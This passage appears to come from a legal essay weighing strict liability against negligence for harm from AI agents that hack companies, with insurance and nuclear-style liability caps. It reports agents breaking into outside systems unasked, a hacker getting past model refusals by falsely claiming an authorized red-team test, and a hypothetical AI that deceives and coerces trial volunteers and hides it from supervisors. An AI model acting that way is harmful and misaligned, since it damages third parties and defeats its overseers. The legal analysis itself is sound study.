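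The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, even without proof of carelessness. Damage includes the destruction or corruption of data, and claimants can recover the cost of restoring it. But only individuals can claim, and only for data they do not use for professional purposes. The directive leaves data leaks to data protection law.

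A person could therefore claim under the directive if a defective program erased their family photographs, but a company could not if the program wiped its servers. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes, such as most factory equipment. It would clearly cover only one of the four losses in the table, the patient's injury, and only if a defective product had caused it. An American court that treated a company's wiped server as damaged property would give business victims more protection than the directive does.

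## Attacks carried out by users, thieves and modified models

Nobody told a model to attack a real company in the July intrusions, but other attacks begin with a person who gives such an instruction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) disclosed a spying operation by a group labeled GTG-1002. According to Porcaro, state-sponsored hackers had used Claude to try to get into American government systems.

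IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* reports that on September 25, 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using AI agents to attack shopping websites, giving them fewer than 100 characters of instructions. Snorre Fagerland, a cybersecurity researcher at NorForge, found the operation because the hacker had left his control software exposed on the internet. In less than a month, the agents tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100. A successful attack typically took about 23 hours. When the agents found no weakness in one large company's public application, they searched for related systems, found a control panel and worked out how to make its server run their commands.

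Fagerland estimates that the hacker spent about $5,000 on AI use, or $50 for each break-in. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* cautions that this is not a confirmed bill. Reuters identified three of the victims as the farm equipment maker Deere, the home appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. Deere saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja said that the hacker had entered only a separate product support site. Reuters could not determine whether the hacker took any data.

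Attackers who break into a computer on purpose commit a crime and would be liable for the damage. But a victim is unlikely to collect anything from a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous hacker, and so has reason to sue whoever built, hosted or lost control of the model.

### A pistol on a belt buckle

On July 25, 1982, an inmate breaking out of an Oregon jail shot Irving Burkett in the head with a .22 caliber pistol small enough to pass as the ornament on a belt buckle. Burkett survived with permanent injuries and sued the manufacturers. After a federal judge dismissed his negligence and product defect claims, Burkett argued that designing, making and marketing such pistols was abnormally dangerous under all six factors of section 520. The judge asked the Oregon Supreme Court whether Burkett was right and, if so, whether the inmate's crime would relieve the manufacturers of liability.

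In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms, Inc* (1985), Justice Jones ruled for the manufacturers on the first question and did not reach the second. Oregon already imposed strict liability for blasting, burning fields, storing natural gas and spraying herbicide from the air. Jones reasoned that those activities are dangerous in themselves, whereas making and selling a properly working pistol hurts nobody until someone fires it. He allowed that a claim about using such a pistol might arguably succeed. No court had accepted Burkett's theory in a decision that still stood, and Jones thought the theory would make manufacturers liable simply because other people can do grave harm with their products.

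The Third Restatement's commentary likewise states, in a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, that it is "not the sale of guns itself that is dangerous" but their improper use. Sellers also have some protection against negligence claims. Another comment reports rulings that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers have valid driver's licenses, even though some buyers will foreseeably drive badly.

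A developer would compare itself to the pistol's manufacturer. The comparison is good if the developer hands over a copy of its model and has no further involvement. It is weaker if the developer sells access over the internet, because the model then runs on computers that the developer controls or rents while it produces every step of the attack. A judge could treat that as using a dangerous thing, which Jones distinguished from selling it. The developer might reply that a telephone company also carries every word of a fraudster's call, but the developer's model generates the attack rather than just transmitting it.

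### Explosives that thieves set off

On December 7, 1973, about 80,000 pounds of explosives blew up in a storage magazine outside Anchorage, damaging buildings within two miles and some farther away. Four young men had broken in and set a charge, apparently to hide their theft of explosives from the site a day or two earlier. The companies responsible for the magazine argued that this deliberate act was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so extraordinary that it relieves the original defendant of liability.

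The Alaska Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Ins. Co.* (1978). Justice Matthews noted that intruders had broken into the companies' magazines at least six times before, and that thieves destroy premises to conceal their crimes often enough that it is not highly extraordinary. An explosion at the site was also the risk that made the storage dangerous. The companies had created that risk for their own benefit, and the neighbors' only connection with the business was the damage they had suffered. Matthews therefore held the companies strictly liable even if they could not have foreseen the "precise details" of the crime.

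Some states would apply strict liability more narrowly. New Mexico's jury instruction (NMOneSource, *Explosives; ultrahazardous activities; absolute liability*) applies it to people who use explosives but not to those who make, store or transport them.

The Alaska and Oregon decisions are consistent because stored explosives, unlike stored pistols, can hurt people without a criminal's help. The same distinction matters under the "all actors" wording of section 20, because a person who deliberately hacks a company is not taking reasonable care. So on the natural reading of section 20, the risk of misuse cannot by itself make an activity abnormally dangerous, however likely the misuse is.

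A plaintiff could get around this by arguing that running the model is abnormally dangerous because of what it does unasked, as in July. If a court agreed, she could cite *Yukon* and argue that a break-in is the same kind of harm whether or not a criminal ordered it. Section 522 of the Second Restatement would help her only partly, because it leaves open whether strict liability still applies when a third person intervenes deliberately. In *Yukon*, Alaska's highest court decided that question against the defendants, but the case involved explosives whose owners knew about six earlier break-ins. If careful developers can stop their models from attacking people unasked, the first step of her argument fails and misuse stays under negligence.

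### Paid accounts

Most customers use the leading closed models through accounts, so the provider can refuse a request or cut the customer off. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes a man with almost no hacking ability who broke into at least 14 companies using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, programs that let a model run commands on a computer. Claude objected to his requests nine times and Codex once. He got past the objections by claiming he was running an "authorized redteam exercise", a security test that the target pays for.

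Companies pay for such tests, so a provider that refused every request for one would turn away legitimate customers. Whether the provider was careless to accept the man's claim depends on how burdensome a check would have been and how many attackers it would have stopped. The provider could have asked for evidence that each target had consented, at least before its model copied a company's files. A jury could decide whether the provider was careless without a ruling that selling access to a model is abnormally dangerous, but only if the judge finds that the provider owed the victims a duty of care.

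Ramakrishnan is unsure how much liability developers should face for misuse they could have foreseen, but he rejects the view that they should face none. He associates that view with the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng, who would place liability on particular applications rather than on the underlying models. Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability here partly because the risk is hard to insure. A model trained only to drive cars can go wrong in a limited number of ways, but a general-purpose model can help with more kinds of wrongdoing than its developer can list. For example, one that makes it much easier to send email also lets a criminal send malicious software to more people. A rule limited to computer break-ins would reduce the insurance problem, because an insurer would at least know what kind of event it was covering.

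The person whose account an attacker uses may also be a victim. The amateur hacker had copied his installation of Claude Code from a Czech developer. Mint's *AI hacks are coming thick and fast and overwhelming the internet* reports that Colin Parsons, a startup founder, woke up to $449 in charges for Anthropic and OpenAI services after an overnight hack. A rule that made users strictly liable would have to apply to the person who instructed the model rather than to the account holder.

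### Stolen and published weights

A thief who copies a model's weights does not need an account, and the developer cannot block the thief's requests or switch off the stolen copy. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should take this risk as seriously as the risks of releasing a model, and that developers have to protect their weights against insiders and hostile governments. Negligence covers a developer that fails to do so, but product liability does not, because the developer has not sold or distributed anything.

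Strict liability would matter most if the developer had guarded its weights as well as anyone reasonably could and a hostile government stole them anyway. A hospital that the thieves then attacked would have no negligence claim against the developer. It could cite *Yukon*, but the explosion in that case happened at the storage site. The thieves had also carried some explosives away, but the court did not have to decide who would be liable if they had used those to blow up a shop in town. Stolen weights are more like the explosives carried away, because they do their damage elsewhere. The hospital could reply that the developer, like the owner of the storage site, kept something dangerous for its own benefit and knew that thieves wanted it.

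A developer that publishes its weights has even less control over them, since anyone can get a copy, but it probably has the best defense against strict liability. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The system looked for targets and weaknesses, found attack tools and launched attacks without human intervention, although the intrusions with confirmed effects involved manual work. Under the reasoning in *Burkett*, DeepSeek would be the manufacturer of a working product that a stranger misused. A victim could still argue that publishing the model was careless, given what DeepSeek knew about its abilities.

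Developers of attack software are in a weaker legal position than developers of general models. Mint reports that hackers have used Artex, an open-source program that automates break-ins, to speed up attacks on hundreds of companies and to steal data on about 68,000 people from South Korean banks. Artex's developers resemble spyware makers because the program is designed to break into networks. But Artex is free, and its developers might be as hard for a victim to identify as the hackers.

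### A university that modifies a model

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that licenses its newest model to a university. The university takes a copy of the weights and fine-tunes the model (trains it further) to diagnose rare diseases. It does this carelessly, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks the university may be liable but finds it hard to believe that any court would hold the developer liable, unless the developer had reason to expect carelessness.

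He supports this with cases about component parts. Courts have refused to impose strict liability on a company that makes a sound part when another manufacturer builds it into a defective machine, partly because the first company could not insure against every use of the part. Insuring against every use is even harder for the developer of a general-purpose model, because customers can adapt the model to far more purposes than they can a valve or a switch.

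The example is convincing against strict liability for everything an AI model does, but it does not show what would happen under a rule limited to hacking, because a wrong diagnosis is not the kind of harm that makes hacking dangerous. Suppose instead that the university fine-tunes the model to test the university's own network and carelessly trains away the behavior that kept the model within bounds. The model then breaks into a hospital and ruins a scanner. This harm fits the rule, and section 522 expressly covers harm caused by a third person's carelessness. If a court had classed the supply of hacking-capable weights as abnormally dangerous, the developer would have to pay for the scanner even though only the university was careless.

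A court could avoid that result by following *Burkett* and designating the operation of such models, rather than their supply, as abnormally dangerous. The university, but not the developer, would then be strictly liable. That seems right where the university holds the weights and decides how to change them. If the developer knew that the university had nobody competent to do the work, the hospital could sue the developer for negligently entrusting a dangerous model to a careless customer.

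### Joint liability for host and user

Porcaro suggests that a hosting provider and a model's user might be jointly and severally liable for harm from testing or using the model. The victim could then collect the whole loss from either defendant, and the one who paid could try to recover a share from the other. Suppose a hacker with only $10,000 uses a hosted model to destroy $3 million of factory equipment. The factory's owner can collect the full $3 million from the host, which can recover at most $10,000 from the hacker. In most attacks like the October campaign, the host would bear nearly the whole loss.

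Holding the host liable is easier to justify if it could have seen the attack and stopped it, but which company is the host is not always clear. An agent needs a server to work from, a program that organizes its actions and a model that generates its responses. Exame's *'Eu sou o Claude'* (2026) explains that these can all come from different suppliers. The amateur hacker ran his coding tools on a server he had broken into. A rule aimed at the server's owner would have made one of his victims pay for the others' losses, so the rule should apply to the company that runs the model.

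If a hacker rents computers and installs an open-weight model on them, the host is a cloud company that may not know what its customer is running. If he uses his own computer, there is no separate host. Porcaro's formula does not mention the developer that published the weights, so the victim would then have a claim only against the hacker.

The formula also covers users who meant no harm. A shopkeeper might ask an agent to check a supplier's stock, and the agent might break into the supplier's database to get the answer. Joint and several liability would let the supplier collect its whole loss from her, whereas under negligence she would owe nothing if her instructions and her choice of agent were sensible. Hackers are liable anyway, so making users strictly liable would mostly affect people like the shopkeeper.

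### Which model carried out the attack

Under strict liability, a victim must still prove who caused the damage. TechRadar reports that the hacker in the October campaign probably used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, but that this is very difficult to determine. Claude Code is a program that organizes a model's work, so if the report is right, Anthropic's software directed the attack but another company's model generated it. A victim would need to establish which software and model were used before deciding whom to sue.

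An agent's statement about which model it runs on does not prove that it runs on that model. Between September 28 and October 8, 2026, agents made more than 2,600 attempts to get information from Amap, a Chinese map service. Exame reports that a research group called Swarmchasers exchanged messages with the agents and that some said they were Claude. The group then asked 12 models to write similar programs and compared the results with 426 programs written by the agents. Claude models used capital letters in the line that opens a web page in 79 to 97 percent of tests, but none of the agents' programs did. About two-thirds of the agents' programs fitted on a single line, compared with 3 to 10 percent of Claude's.

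The researchers also asked models to identify themselves. With no standing instructions, Hy3, from the Chinese company Tencent, claimed to be Claude in 29 of 36 tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 9 of 44. This could have happened if a developer trained its model on Claude's answers, including the way Claude introduces itself. The researchers could not determine which model was behind the Amap attempts. Their evidence would help Anthropic defend itself, but a plaintiff could not use it to identify another company to sue.

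Investigators have done better when attackers made mistakes. In the amateur hacker's case, the hijacked server happened to belong to an acquaintance of OALABS, a group that studies malicious software. The acquaintance gave OALABS the hacker's entire working folder, which held more than 1,000 sessions with the two coding tools, including the prompts and the models' written reasoning.

Complete records of an attack may show that several models took part. The Bulgarian site Таралеж reports in *Хакер използва AI, за да проникне в десетки организации за пет дни* that a hacker used models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and an older version of Claude, to break into at least 30 websites in September 2026. Investigators found details of at least 618,000 credit cards on his servers. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one model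 used the progress another had already made in breaking into a system.

If one model finds a way in and another copies the data, a court could treat both as causes of the loss. The victim's position is worse if the evidence shows only that one of three developers' models carried out the whole attack. If no evidence distinguishes the models, there is a one-in-three chance that any given developer's model did it. A civil plaintiff normally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, so the victim would lose against all three developers unless the court relaxed that rule.

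The evidence available to a victim depends on how the attacker got the model:

| How the attacker got the model | Who is likely to have records | What the victim still has to overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Own account | The provider | Working out which provider to ask |
| Someone else's account | The provider, under the wrong name | Separating the attacker from the account holder |
| Stolen weights | The attacker; the developer may have evidence of the theft | Linking the attack to the stolen copy |
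| Open weights on rented computers | The attacker; the cloud company may know who paid | Getting the attacker's prompts, or other proof of the model |
| Open weights on the attacker's own computer | The attacker alone | Finding the attacker and the computer |

Strict liability would therefore be easiest to enforce against providers that keep records. A developer that publishes its weights receives no logs from the people who download them, so victims could seldom prove that its model was used to attack them. The developer would face less liability than a provider whose model did the same damage, even though the provider could have closed the attacker's account. A law requiring providers to keep better logs would help victims of attacks that used hosted models, but it would widen this difference in liability.

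Negligence also requires a causal link between the developer's careless act and the harm, which Weil considers a serious obstacle. Suppose a provider carelessly believes a hacker who claims to be running an authorized test. The victim has to show that a proper check would have prevented the break-in, and the provider will answer that the hacker would have switched to an open-weight model. That answer is plausible when an attack costs between $3 and $180 per target, as in the September campaign.

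Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this kind of proof, as in *Zuchowicz*. That reply fits a provider's failure to check for permission well, because the check is meant to prevent unauthorized break-ins. The jury could infer that the provider's carelessness mattered without knowing what the hacker would otherwise have done. But the victim would first have to show that the hacker used that provider's model, and most of the companies in the October campaign could not do so without the hacker's logs.

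## Effects on developers' incentives, and damages too large to pay

A developer that expects to pay for break-ins has a reason to prevent them, and supporters of strict liability think it would prevent more if it had to pay for every one. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it less incentive to prevent harm when the possible damage exceeds its assets.

### How carefully and how much

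Economists distinguish how carefully a company carries on an activity from how much of the activity it does, and Judge Posner relied on that distinction in the acrylonitrile case. Shavell argues that negligence gives a company a reason to take care but not to limit how much of the activity it does, while strict liability gives it a reason to do both, because it also pays for harm that reasonable care doesn't prevent.

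Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution in its hacking tests, but each batch of 100,000 runs still does an average of $1 million of damage to outsiders. After its own costs, the first batch is worth $5 million to the developer, the second $3 million, the third $1.5 million and the fourth $500,000. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for the damage, so it runs all four. Under strict liability, it stops after three, because the fourth would cost it $1 million in damages. Stopping there is also better for society, unless the fourth batch has public benefits that the developer isn't paid for.

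A jury could easily see that a developer had forgotten to close an internet connection, but it would have much more trouble deciding that 300,000 runs were reasonable and 400,000 were not.

Weil extends this point to the decision to build or release a frontier model, objecting that courts applying negligence look only for missing precautions. Weil also expects strict liability to produce better precautions. Negligence requires only well-established safety practices, so a developer that already follows them doesn't reduce the damages it owes by inventing a better one. Under strict liability, the developer would avoid paying for any harm the invention prevents.

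Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless. He adds that the economists' distinction between doing too much of an activity and taking too little care in it is not fixed. A risky release can be described either way, and he finds it more natural to call it too little care. Jurors don't hear about the distinction anyway. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide whether the defendant did something that a reasonably careful person would not have done in the same situation. Judges do sometimes keep a claim that the activity itself was negligent from reaching a jury, and the Third Restatement's commentary mentions that possibility where a plaintiff argues that merely making a product was negligent.

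His reply works well for a single large decision, such as whether to release a model that might shut down hospitals, but less well for the fourth batch of tests, where each run is defensible and the danger comes from the total number of runs. Strict liability therefore has its clearest advantage in influencing how much routine testing and use developers undertake.

### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

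This assumes that the developer can pay. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability often gives such a defendant less reason to be careful than negligence liability does.

He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion choosing between two ways to release a new model. Each carries a 1 percent risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the safer one. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release might help persuade a jury that the developer had been careful. If the developer had $800 billion and the safer release improved its chance of winning by ten percentage points, that improvement would be worth $800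 million to it, given the 1 percent risk of disaster.

His second example includes the cost of precautions. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion of damage, and can reduce the risk by adopting one of three safety regimes. The table below shows his cost and risk figures. The last two columns are not in his article, but follow from his figures if the developer still has $5 billion after paying for safety.

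| Safety regime | Cost | Risk of disaster | Expected harm to others | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime would be best for society. Its total cost, counting both precautions and expected harm, is $400 million, compared with $1.05 billion for the advanced regime and $2.01 billion for the basic one. But the developer can lose only $5 billion, so a 1 percent risk of disaster has an expected cost to it of $50 million rather than $2 billion, and it chooses the basic regime.

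Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence would give this developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes, but his figures support this only for the advanced one. If the law requires the advanced regime and courts make no mistakes, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the $60 million it would expect to lose with the basic regime. It would still choose the advanced regime if it were unsure how a jury would decide, as long as it thought it had a better than 60 percent chance of winning with that regime and no chance with the basic one.

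This developer would never adopt the comprehensive regime, even if doing so guaranteed that it would win in court, because the regime costs $200 million and ignoring the law has an expected cost of only $60 million. Yet Judge Hand's formula requires the comprehensive regime, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced regime and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. If a court applied the formula correctly, the developer would therefore choose the basic regime, just as it would under strict liability. Negligence would lead this developer to take more precaution than strict liability would only if the court set the standard below reasonable care.

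The comparison changes as the developer gets richer. The next table shows which regime a developer would choose at different levels of wealth, using the same figures and again assuming that courts make no mistakes.

| Developer's assets | Strict liability | Negligence, if the law requires the advanced regime | Negligence, if the law requires the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $4 billion | Basic | Basic | Basic |
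| $4 billion to $8 billion | Basic | Advanced | Basic |
| $8 billion to $30 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Advanced, in breach of the law |
| $30 billion to $37.5 billion | Advanced | Advanced | Comprehensive |
| Over $37.5 billion | Comprehensive | Advanced | Comprehensive |

Negligence produces more safety than strict liability only in two fairly narrow ranges of developer wealth. A developer with more than $37.5 billion will choose the comprehensive regime under strict liability, whatever standard a court would set. Under negligence, it will do so only if the court requires that regime, and a judge or jury who underestimates the danger may not require it. A developer with more than $200 billion can pay for the whole disaster, so under strict liability its expected costs equal society's.

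Ramakrishnan also argues, without relying on these figures, that strict liability could weaken the influence of a company's lawyers. Under negligence, they can tell managers that following the best safety practices might save the company from bankruptcy. Under strict liability they can't, and he worries that programmers and businesspeople who pay less attention to risk would then make more of the decisions. But the lawyers could still point out that preventing accidents prevents lawsuits, so his argument applies mainly to disasters that would bankrupt a strictly liable company whether or not it had followed those practices.

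### What developers can pay

Anthropic is much richer than the developer in the example. It published the filing for its initial public offering in October 2026. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that it had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June. Only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

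A strictly liable developer with $132 billion to lose would expect to pay $332 million with the comprehensive regime, $710 million with the advanced regime and $1.33 billion with the basic regime. The insolvency example therefore supports strict liability for a company as rich as Anthropic, but at most negligence for much smaller companies.

Cash is only a rough measure of what a company has to lose. Anthropic has also signed contracts for computing power and other infrastructure that could cost it up to $807 billion. It can cancel some of them, but if it went bankrupt, suppliers might compete with victims for its remaining money. Its shareholders, however, would lose more than the company's cash. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that people familiar with the offering expected it to value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion.

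Even that much wealth is not enough for the worst cases. Suppose a further precaution costs $2 billion and lowers the risk of a $5 trillion disaster from 0.1 to 0.05 percent. It is worth taking because it would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm. But it would reduce expected losses by only $66 million for a company with $132 billion, and by $750 million for one that stood to lose $1.5 trillion. The threat of liability would not give either company enough reason to take the precaution.

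### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that nobody can collect damages for a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the courts. He proposes making developers pay for the risk of such a disaster before it happens. When a smaller accident suggests that something much worse could easily have happened, courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and are meant to punish or deter.

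In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 of them, and each loses $100,000, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the victims, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

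Current law poses two obstacles to such an award. A plaintiff can get punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a developer that was merely careless, or that took reasonable care, would not owe them. Due process concerns have also made courts reluctant to award punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and in this example they are 200 times larger. Weil thinks state courts or a legislature could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness.

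The punitive award also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. If a jury decides that an intrusion like the July breach carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster, the award would be $50 million. At one in a million it would be $500,000, and at one in a thousand it would be $500 million. Experts for the two sides could easily disagree by that much. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk, if only implicitly, before anything has gone wrong, while a jury can learn from the way the system failed.

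His example also leaves out how often near misses happen. If only one in ten such systems ever caused a smaller accident that led to a lawsuit, a developer deciding whether to use one would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. To make up the difference, the award would have to be $20 billion, itself enough to bankrupt many companies. Weil concedes a version of this problem when he says his approach works badly if developers expect few warnings before a catastrophe.

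He also concedes that the cheapest way to prevent small accidents might do little to prevent large ones. Cutting test agents off from the internet would stop most intrusions like those in July, but it would not make a released model less useful to someone attacking a power grid. In that case, punitive damages would mainly encourage developers to avoid the small accidents that lead to lawsuits.

### Compulsory insurance

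A law could instead require developers to insure against harm they could not pay for themselves. Weil would make the required amount of insurance rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not use its model unless an insurer would cover it at an affordable price or investors put up enough money to take the insurer's place. Developers would therefore have to pay for the risk as soon as they deployed a model, even if no accident ever happened.

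Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger. An insurance premium turns an uncertain future loss into a certain present cost, so even an overconfident developer has to take it into account.

Insurance would solve the problem in Ramakrishnan's example if the insurer could tell the safety regimes apart. If it covered the full $200 billion and charged a premium equal to the expected harm, the developer with $5 billion would pay, including the premium, $2.01 billion for the basic regime, $1.05 billion for the advanced one and $400 million for the comprehensive one. It would therefore choose the comprehensive regime. If the insurer couldn't see which regime the developer was using, it would have to charge the same premium for all three, and the developer would go back to the basic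 one. Compulsory insurance therefore requires inspections as well as enough money to cover the harm.

The insurance market in 2026 was far too small. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, offered policies covering errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That is one four-thousandth of the damage in the example. George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, said the big AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Testudo sells this kind of insurance, so he has an interest in stressing the shortage.

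Anthropic similarly warns investors in its filing that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance also did not fully cover a smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

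Insurers were also excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms that many insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* says the broadest one removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation. Bodily injury and property damage are the losses that strict liability for dangerous activities covers, so a business with this exclusion could face a new kind of claim without insurance. Verisk was considering similar exclusions for AI agents.

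By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. An insurer that files an exclusion can use it but does not necessarily do so. AIG, for instance, said it adopts the standard forms automatically. Aon, an insurance broker, estimated that more than 90 percent of the AI risks under existing policies were "silent", meaning the policy neither included nor excluded them. It might take a second lawsuit to decide whether such a policy covers an AI agent's break-in.

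Even the new insurance policies written for AI have gaps. Some cover a model only if the customer has listed it and uses it for the declared purpose. OpenAI's agents were meant to attack practice software but attacked Hugging Face instead, so an insurer could argue that such a policy did not apply. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems whose workings the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model.

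In this market, a law requiring $200 billion of cover would amount to a ban for any developer that could not put up the money itself. Anthropic's cash would cover about two-thirds of it, and few rivals could cover as much. Some people may want such a ban, but a legislature should enact it openly rather than through an insurance requirement. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that a lack of cover will slow the use of AI and proposes government measures to help an insurance market develop. A requirement that began at a few hundred million dollars and rose as insurers learned more would be more practical, though it would leave the largest disasters uncovered.

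### The nuclear model

American nuclear power began with a similar shortage of insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear power producers to buy insurance but limits how much they can owe after an accident. In effect, the public bears the damage above that limit.

Trout would adapt this system to events in which an AI system causes a catastrophe or easily could have. The developer would be liable without proof of fault and would have few defenses. It would be the only party liable, so victims would not have to work out whether to sue the developer, the cloud company or the user. Its liability would be capped, and it would have to carry insurance.

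Trout argues that a cap set well above developers' assets, together with compulsory insurance, would increase what victims can collect, because bankruptcy already limits what developers pay. Without a cap, premiums would be too high for anyone to pay. Trout also thinks that raising the cap far above a figure such as $200 billion would only make developers do less, without making them more careful.

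A $200 billion cap may no longer exceed what a developer has to lose. It is about one and a half times Anthropic's cash at the end of June, and far below the value that investors were expected to place on the company, so Anthropic's shareholders could lose less with the cap than without it. The cap would have to rise with developers' wealth for Trout's argument to remain sound.

Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Catastrophes are too rare for them to set premiums from past claims, so they would have to study how accidents could happen and inspect the companies they insure. Nuclear insurers already do this. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sends specialist engineers to power plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. A separate insurer owned by the nuclear companies requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations,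 an industry body that inspects plants. The institute once helped force out two senior executives at a power company by showing the company's board the warnings that managers had ignored.

This kind of supervision looks useful when applied to the July breach. An inspector with the institute's authority could have asked why OpenAI's on-call team had let the run continue after the June alert. But the nuclear inspectors could rely on engineers' existing understanding of reactors, while AI insurers would start with a much poorer understanding of the systems they cover.

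Weil objects to the nuclear model for the same reason. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the law does not have to rely on the owner's fear of liability. Nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe, so he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes or pay an insurer to bear it. He thinks capping damages makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims.

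A cap on liability reduces a developer's incentive to prevent the largest disasters, but that incentive is already weak for any disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Victims would recover more from a capped fund with money in it than from an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company. The cap weakens incentives most when the developer could have paid more than the cap, which is increasingly true of the richest companies.

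Making only the developer liable would also give cloud companies and users less reason to take care, since they would not have to pay for their own carelessness. The nuclear precedent is less helpful here, because a power company controls its plant much more closely than a developer controls what thousands of customers do with a model.

### Testing and disclosure

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers in their models. If a company's tests show that its model attacks outsiders, a plaintiff can use the results to help prove that the model caused the damage and that the company knew about the risk. That knowledge can support punitive damages as well as compensation. Ramakrishnan compares this with lawsuits over toxic chemicals, where manufacturers have had similar reasons not to study their products. Regulators often require those manufacturers to test anyway, but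 no comparable system exists for AI.

He thinks strict liability would probably make the problem worse. A developer that tests carefully can use its records in a negligence case to show that it took reasonable care. Under strict liability the same records are no defense to a claim for compensation, and any evidence about what caused the damage becomes more valuable to the plaintiff. He also warns that a developer might release a model in a form that leaves victims without logs, and that under strict liability it need not worry about a jury finding that choice careless.

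Strict liability affects evidence that mainly helps victims, such as logs that identify the developer's model, differently from evidence that helps prevent the next accident. Under strict liability, a developer must pay for the harm its escaped agents cause even if every other company would have missed the flaw, so it can save money by finding out how they escaped and preventing future escapes. Under negligence, it has less to gain from finding the flaw, because it might have avoided liability anyway by following standard practice. Strict liability can therefore make a developer more eager to learn about a danger but less willing to tell anyone else.

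A badly drawn rule could also discourage developers from learning through tests. Suppose a set of hacking tests would cause $2 million of damage to outsiders but reveal a flaw that would cause $10 million of damage after the model's release. If the developer is strictly liable for both, it runs the tests. If it is strictly liable only for damage during tests, and would probably win a negligence case after release, it saves money by releasing the model without running them. A rule limited to hacking tests, which is the simplest way to cover the July intrusions, has this weakness.

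Liability can also discourage developers from disclosing harm their agents caused. Suppose a developer finds that its agents did $10 million of physical damage to another company's equipment, and the victim does not know whose agents they were. If the developer comes forward, it can expect to pay $10 million under strict liability, but $5 million under negligence if it has an even chance of persuading a jury that it was careful. It has a reason to keep quiet under either rule, but a stronger one under strict liability. Weil's punitive damages would strengthen that reason further, because the largest awards would be for the near misses that other developers most need to know about.

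OpenAI and Anthropic did come forward in July, and Anthropic notified organizations that had not noticed its models' intrusions. This shows that developers have motives besides avoiding lawsuits, including protecting their reputations. But the two companies came forward when a victim would probably have had to prove carelessness, and when most of the losses were of a kind that courts might not compensate. Ramakrishnan thinks it is unwise to assume that AI companies are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

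Insurance can have the same effect inside a company. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could in some circumstances refuse to cover executives' personal liability if staff had reported a safety problem under the industry's voluntary agreement. He saw this as a way to give the agreement some force. The prospect of losing coverage could also give executives a reason to discourage staff from writing such reports.

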